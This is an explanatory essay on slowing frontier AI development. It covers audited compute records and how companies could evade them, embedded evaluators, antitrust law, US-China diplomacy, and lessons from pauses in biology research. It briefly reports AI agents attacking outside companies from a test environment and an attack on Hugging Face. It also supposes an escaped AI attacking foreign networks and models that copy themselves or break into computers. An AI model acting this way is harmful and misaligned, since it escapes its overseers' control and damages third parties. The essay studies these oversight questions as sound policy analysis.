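Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite in their model, where companies that know more about their rivals take more risks. But each company in the model makes a single choice and can't respond to what others do. Information about rivals is more useful when a company can react to cheating, because the prospect of a reaction discourages rivals from cheating.

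Fudenberg and Koh's model also treats an AI system as harmless until its release. But OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies from a test environment, so secrecy can hide danger as well as progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten the delay. Checking how companies use their chips is another way to do this.

### Audited records of computing power

Larsen and Dean propose a compute cap backed by audited records. These would include a log of every job, with the chip type, the time and the person responsible. For research jobs, the company would also record the code, the data and which AI agent started the job. For customer use, it would record the account, the model and the amount of text, and keep the conversation unless the customer's terms forbid it.

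After sorting the jobs, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and a list of discrepancies that the outside auditor couldn't resolve.

Larsen and Dean think a false report should have consequences. They would first put the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, then move them to documents that carry real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check their own staff more carefully, to avoid signing a false statement by accident.

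A company could cheat by misdescribing the jobs that auditors see, such as by labeling capabilities research as something else. This is especially hard to catch because the boundary between capabilities research and other work is vague. A company could also use chips outside the auditors' view, including another company's. Larsen and Dean worry about both because staff under pressure can do either without explicitly lying, by interpreting the rules generously.

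A company might also split a large job into small ones that each stay under a legal limit. Seferis and Fist's *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* examines ways to do this and proposes a method cloud providers could use to detect it.

Larsen and Dean think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown if companies try hard to get around it. They claim that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company with a 15% cap on capabilities research could be using 21%. By Tadepalli's formula, it would progress 16% to 40% faster than it would at 15%. This would weaken a slowdown without making it pointless. However, the 6% is an estimate for a system nobody has built, and Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

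Lifland argues that almost every kind of slowdown needs these records, including those that don't mention computing power. To check a waiting period, for example, an auditor has to know that no hidden chips are running the new model. The auditor also has to check that the company isn't getting around the rule by using a publicly available model, its own or a rival's, to do the research.

Verifying a treaty would be harder, because governments can hide data centers and spy on inspectors. David (in Somerville) (2026) explains in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to stop training today would probably mean switching data centers off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers run again for permitted uses, so governments would give up much less by signing.

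### What embedded evaluators have reported

To study Anthropic's acceleration, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time at the company. They held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, which answers part of Karpf's question about who would pay evaluators, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

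In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic, 2026). EconoTimes reported that six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can remove confidential information from what they publish. METR may then disclose the removal and whether a finding depended on the missing material.

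These terms are better than earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing.

The first results under the new terms came out on November 5, including the finding that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less specialized for tests than other companies' models.

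METR also disagreed with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that depended on the company's goodwill might have left that out.

The biggest weakness is that the public can't see much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. After a committee of the British House of Commons asked about this, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that Anthropic would not show the missing material even to the committee because it could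 speed up other developers. The company accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

For a shared slowdown to hold, a rival needs to know how fast Anthropic is going, and METR could publish that without revealing Anthropic's methods. But the rival would have to trust METR's judgment and would need the same information about every other frontier company. OpenAI's pilot began only in November. So far the evaluators have documented an acceleration at a company whose chief executive wants a slowdown. That shows they can report unwelcome findings, but it doesn't show that anyone will act on them.

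Evaluators who work inside a company can also notice things that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. But access doesn't guarantee good judgment. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

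### Competition law

Companies that agree to slow down together could break the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious when competitors agree to produce less. An agreement about the pace of research can also count as a restraint of trade. In 1969 the largest American carmakers settled a lawsuit in which the government accused them of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls.

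Safety is a weak defense against an antitrust challenge. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, reasoning that Congress had chosen competition and a private group could not override that choice because the group thought competition was harmful. An agreement among AI companies to limit progress would invite the same objection.

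Companies can do a lot without taking this risk. Each can slow down by itself, admit evaluators or publish how much computing power it uses, and they can jointly ask Congress for a law. Shared testing standards are also easier to defend than a limit on output. In September, Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). He is right about most safety work, but a joint speed limit is the part of Amodei's plan most likely to need an exemption. Even Irving's conditional pause would need careful wording, because American regulators have acted against companies just for inviting rivals to collude.

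The government could help in several ways. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to sue over a particular plan, but this doesn't bind private plaintiffs, who can win three times their losses, or regulators in other countries. Congress could exempt agreements from antitrust law if a public agency approves and supervises them. The simplest option is a law that sets the pace for everyone, because companies would then be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement. A law would also bind companies that didn't want to join.

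The legal obstacle exists for a good reason. Companies that slow down together face less pressure to cut prices or improve their products, and they might want the slowdown to last longer than safety requires. An agency that approves a limit should therefore also be able to end it.

### What the White House Accord restrains

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, is the main American agreement so far. It calls for internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is legally voluntary, but Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reported that it is "morally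 binding" and that legislation might follow.

Reuters reported on December 3 that the six companies in the accord had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

If companies meet these deadlines, they will find it harder to neglect existing safety methods. The accord still doesn't limit the pace of development, but the auditors could become useful for a slowdown. Since they already have access to a company's records, they could later check its chips too, though the accord doesn't yet require that.

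### Steps between the United States and China

Amodei has described several possible agreements with rival governments, from easiest to hardest. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release. The hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, which he compares to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

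The US and Chinese governments have taken only small steps. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This limits one use of AI but doesn't affect how fast anyone develops it.

A hotline for AI incidents between the United States and China would be useful in an emergency, but it would not slow AI development in either country. If an American AI system escaped and attacked Chinese networks, officials could explain that it was an accident before China treated it as an act of war. A hotline could also help the two governments investigate suspected violations of a later treaty, though it couldn't show whether a country was racing in secret.

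In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's government called for AI to remain under human control, said that all countries have an equal right to develop it, and opposed forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. Neither proposal included a limit on the pace of development.

This leaves room for a treaty, but probably not for one that fixes America's lead in place. China would have little reason to accept a limit on the pace of development that kept it permanently behind, and the United States would have little reason to accept one that let China catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower does not face this problem because the leader waits for it.

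The AI Futures Project recommends starting a slowdown with American companies and making it international as early as possible. Slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones somewhat, because Chinese companies learn from American models through distillation. But it would narrow the American lead.

### What restraint could cost

Carlsmith supports building the ability to slow down, which he calls "building the brakes", and takes the possible harm seriously. He argues that anyone who accepts that safety might require a major slowdown, but still rejects one, has no plan for surviving if it does. An opponent could answer that a slowdown would fail when people needed it most, or would make things worse. Carlsmith agrees that these practical questions are the hard ones.

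One danger is that careful countries hold back while authoritarian ones carry on. Amodei replies that slowing AI development from extremely fast to somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". This is reasonable if the slowdown is shorter than the careful countries' lead, but less convincing if it is longer and there is no treaty. A treaty doesn't remove the danger, because the most careless government has the most to gain by cheating.

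Better training methods make cheating more dangerous over time. Carlsmith notes that governments can watch chips more easily than ideas, so any chips that escape control can do more as methods improve. The AI Futures Project expects that a country could hide about 1.5% of its chips. If training a given model took a third as many operations each year as the year before, after four years the hidden chips could do as much as 122% of the country's chips could at the start. Banning research into better methods would slow this down, but such a ban is hard to enforce.

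A shared slowdown could also concentrate power. Stopping everyone requires an authority that can find and prevent forbidden work. If safe projects are allowed to continue, the authority also has to judge which ones qualify, and participating countries might have to share valuable methods with it. Its members could use their position to favor their own companies or to control the most powerful AI themselves.

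A plain halt is simpler, and governments could work out later how to approve new projects. Carlsmith warns that a halt might not give them much time. If some developers evade it, governments will soon need safety research and a way to decide what to allow. *AI 2040* tries to limit the concentration of power by making research public and keeping several companies in business, but that makes it easier for cheaters to learn the latest methods. None of these designs avoids both problems.

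Within one country, the danger is that leading companies write rules that protect them from newcomers. Limiting only frontier developers would reduce this danger, since a small company could still grow until it reached the frontier. Carlsmith also worries that a badly run slowdown could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

These drawbacks grow the longer a slowdown lasts and the more it covers. Audited records and embedded evaluators have much smaller drawbacks, and governments could use them whether or not they later decided to slow AI down. Carlsmith's argument therefore supports building the tools for restraint now more strongly than it supports any particular treaty.

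### What would settle the question

Two frontier companies could start with a slowdown that is easy to reverse. Each would publish audited figures on its computing power, promise a modest cap for six months, and let the same evaluators report on both. If they kept to the cap while one of them was losing ground, a shared slowdown would look much more feasible. They would first need the Justice Department to say clearly whether they may agree to this, which would also show how serious the legal obstacle is.

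Companies should test the auditors before relying on such figures. Staff could disguise some capabilities research as customer service or run it on outside chips, then see how much the auditors find. If the auditors missed much more than 6%, limits on computing power would need wider safety margins or better monitoring.

The United States and China could each let the other inspect one large data center under agreed rules. Inspectors would try to determine what the chips were doing without learning the details of the models. Success would not prove that either country had declared all its data centers, but if inspectors failed at a site both governments had chosen, a treaty would still have to rely on switching chips off.

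## What earlier pauses in risky science did for safety

Some people want an international halt to AI development, and others want the leading developer to pause while it is ahead. Both groups expect a pause to produce safety research that companies would not otherwise do. Amodei doubts that pausing AI development is feasible, and Decker expects that a pause would never end. Researchers and governments have paused dangerous experiments in biology, and those pauses provide some evidence. In 2023 thousands of people asked AI companies to pause too.

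| Pause | Who called for it | Length | Who complied | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Eleven leading researchers | About 7 months | Everyone | Graded safety rules |
| Transmissible bird flu, 2012 | The researchers doing the work | About a year (planned: 60 days) | Researchers in the field | National rules on containment |
| Certain virus experiments, 2014 | The US government | About 3 years | Researchers with federal money | Review of each risky project before funding |
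| Large AI training runs, 2023 | A non-profit and over 30,000 signers | Never began (planned: 6 months) | No leading company | Nothing |

All three pauses in biology ended, which is some evidence against Decker's prediction. But they produced more rules than research.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species into recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. A colleague warned him that it might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut, so Berg put off the work. In 1973 Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to join DNA, and other biologists asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks.

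Berg led the committee that the academy set up. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Berg and his colleagues admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

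Everyone complied with the pause, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995). It probably helped that the pause covered only some experiments, and that Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen, who had the most to gain from the new method, signed the letter.

Scientists learned little about the danger during those seven months. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, points out that they needed the experiments they had stopped to get the answers. Three groups of experts were supposed to write reports on the risks. One wrote a long analysis that later shaped the official rules, but another misunderstood the schedule and drafted its report the night before the conference.

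That conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast, with about 150 participants from 13 countries. On the last morning, the participants voted overwhelmingly that work should continue with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Four or five people opposed the final statement, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the call for a pause. The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, adopted the statement as interim rules.

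*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of precautions. The main idea was to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment.

| Risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Staff-only access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
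| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs from drifting out, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, bacteria that have passed rigorous tests of whether they can survive outside |

Scientists agreed not to do some experiments even at the highest level, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from very dangerous germs.

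The weakened bacteria were the most original safety measure. This approach, called biological containment, changes an organism so that it can't survive if it escapes. One group at Asilomar designed a safer virus overnight. The geneticist Roy Curtiss offered to engineer a strain of *E. coli* that would quickly destroy itself outside the laboratory, as Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reported.

NIH issued full guidelines in July 1976. They required some experiments to use bacteria so weak that, on average, only one in 100 million would survive outside the lab. For the strictest level, researchers also had to test the bacteria by feeding them to animals (National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*). So most of the safety work came after the pause, while research continued under the interim rules.

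The rules stayed strict until the end of 1978. By then biologists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous, and Curtiss himself was calling for looser rules. *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health.

The danger turned out to be so small that nobody can tell how well the precautions would have worked against a real one. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), written for MIRI as a comparison with AI, notes that the weakened bacteria were hardier than scientists had believed. It also gives an example of the limits of even good precautions. If organisms escape about once a month and new procedures halve the chance, the procedures would halve the suffering from an organism that causes stomach aches, but would delay a disaster by only about a month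 if the organism could destroy civilization.

### The bird flu halt of 2012

Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier's version needed as few as five mutations. On January 20, 2012, the two teams and other flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to work that could make the virus spread more easily among mammals (University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012)).

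At first the researchers wanted time to explain the benefits of their work and how they kept it safe. They then extended the halt so that governments could review the laboratories' safety and security. The reviews took much longer than 60 days, partly because each country made its own decision. Canada required the highest level of containment, while Dutch advisers thought an enhanced version of the level below was enough.

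In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that researchers with their governments' approval should resume their work. The researchers declared the halt over in January 2013, although some countries had not finished their reviews. AI companies in the first country to finish its safety rules could similarly have little reason to wait for the last country to finish.

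The halt also didn't stop the knowledge from spreading. The second of the two original studies came out in June 2012, while the experiments were still on hold. Butler (2012), in *Freeze on mutant-flu research set to thaw*, reported fears that more laboratories would take up the work and multiply the risk of an accident. Laboratories got clearer rules that year, but those rules could do little to contain a method that had already been published.

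### The American funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In October 2014, after safety incidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a germ new abilities. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals (NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*). Laboratories abroad or with private funding could continue.

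The government used the time to weigh the risks and benefits of such experiments and write a policy. A consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, produced a long study for NIH, and the government's biosecurity advisers made recommendations in 2016. NIH ended the pause in December 2017. From then on, the Department of Health and Human Services would review proposed experiments that might create a more dangerous pandemic germ, and could recommend changes or advise against funding them.

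Virologists objected that the pause also stopped useful work, such as developing animals for testing MERS drugs and vaccines, and NIH soon exempted some of these projects. Others waited years. According to the health department (HHS), two of the first three projects it reviewed under the new policy had passed scientific review in 2013, before the pause held them up. Experts welcomed the new policy, but some said it left important questions open, including how journals should handle the results (CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*).

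A government can therefore make a pause hold for years if it controls the funding. But three years is a long time for a review. If the same experiments had been advancing quickly elsewhere, the United States might not have finished its policy before the danger arrived.

### The AI pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter whose signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop quickly. Under their proposal, other AI research could continue, and companies could keep selling existing systems.

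Fortune (2023) reported that the letter's early signers included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. No pause followed, and Musk announced his own frontier AI company, xAI, that July. Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected companies to stop, and blamed a "race to the bottom".

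Like Berg's letter, the AI letter asked for a narrow and temporary pause. But Berg's co-signers were running the experiments they wanted to stop, so by signing they also promised to stop their own work. Most people who signed the AI letter had no frontier training run to give up.

The letter may still have affected politics. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. But ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue, so some of this would probably have happened anyway.

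### How AI development differs

There are fewer frontier AI developers today than there were biology laboratories in 1974, which should make an agreement easier. But the biologists mostly depended on one funder, NIH. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that NIH could stop funding anyone who broke its rules, and that companies that took no NIH money complied voluntarily. Frontier AI companies get their money from customers and investors, so a government would need a law to have the same power over them.

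AI companies would also have to keep to a pause with far more money at stake than biologists had in 1975, when recombinant DNA had no practical use yet. Two years later, university teams were competing to put the insulin gene into bacteria, and one at the University of California broke the NIH rules by using carrier DNA that an NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the California team had finished so quickly when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer. The team destroyed the bacteria, and the violation was apparently accidental, but it happened soon after speed became valuable.

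Nobody inspected laboratories during the 1974 pause, and a biologist could have broken it with ordinary equipment. But scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it, so a biologist who broke the pause could hardly benefit without admitting it. An AI company, however, can profit from a method it keeps secret. A large training run is easier to detect than an experiment in a test tube because it needs so many chips, though inspectors also have to find out what the chips are being used for.

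Containment may be the biggest difference. Biologists could weaken a bacterium and still learn what they wanted from it, whereas AI companies sell the abilities that make a model dangerous. They can remove some narrow knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, but customers might not buy a model that is too weak to escape. Biologists could also relax their rules as they learned more, because the bacteria stayed much the same. Each new AI model is more capable than the last, so rules for AI may have to get stricter even as people learn more.

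### Arguments over the Asilomar comparison

Supporters of AI regulation often refer to Asilomar. The Future of Life Institute held a meeting there in 2017 to write principles for AI, and its 2023 letter cites those principles. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* draws the lesson that oversight and innovation can go together. Biology flourished under the Asilomar rules, but this is weaker evidence about AI if AI's rules need to last or become stricter.

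Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work for later controversies, such as those over stem cells and modified crops. He argued that Asilomar succeeded because scientists raised the alarm themselves and acted before a lasting opposition had formed, and that the later disputes also involved economic self-interest and conflicts over values. AI researchers have also raised the alarm themselves, but Berg's point about economic interests applies to AI at least as strongly.

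Others think Asilomar was less admirable than its reputation. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that worries about the dangers had led to the meeting, but most of the scientists there were more excited about the research. At the conference, the group Science for the People circulated a letter arguing that biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves. The historian Sheldon Krimsky later complained that the scientists had considered only experiments they wanted to do and had ignored commercial uses. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) use the history of biotechnology to criticize the AI principles written at Asilomar.

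Asilomar's narrow agenda may have been necessary. Some of the original leaders met again 25 years later and agreed that the conference had succeeded only because its organizers limited it to safety (Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015)). That suggests an AI agreement should start with a few specific dangers and leave issues such as jobs and copyright to other agreements. But a conference run by developers could leave out whatever they would rather not discuss, including whether to build superintelligence at all.

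In 2015, Grace thought AI differed from recombinant DNA mainly because fewer leading scientists were worried and the danger seemed at least fifteen years away. Now many leading AI researchers are worried, and some expect the danger within a few years. Grace also doubted that the biologists would have closed down their field if the experiments had looked moderately dangerous, because they so badly wanted to continue. AI companies have the same motive and also face pressure from investors.

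### What would settle the question

Historians could look for records of how often harmless organisms escaped from laboratories after Asilomar, as Grace suggests. If escapes became much rarer, the precautions would probably have helped against a dangerous organism too. Otherwise, Asilomar would be a better example of scientists cooperating than of precautions improving safety.

AI developers could test whether their field has an equivalent of the weakened bacteria. One company would build a model that is useful for research but lacks the skills to copy itself or break into other computers. Outside experts would then try to restore those skills. If restoring them cost nearly as much as training a new model, a pause spent on such designs could provide lasting protection. If it took only a few days and a few chips, developers would need another safeguard before resuming training.
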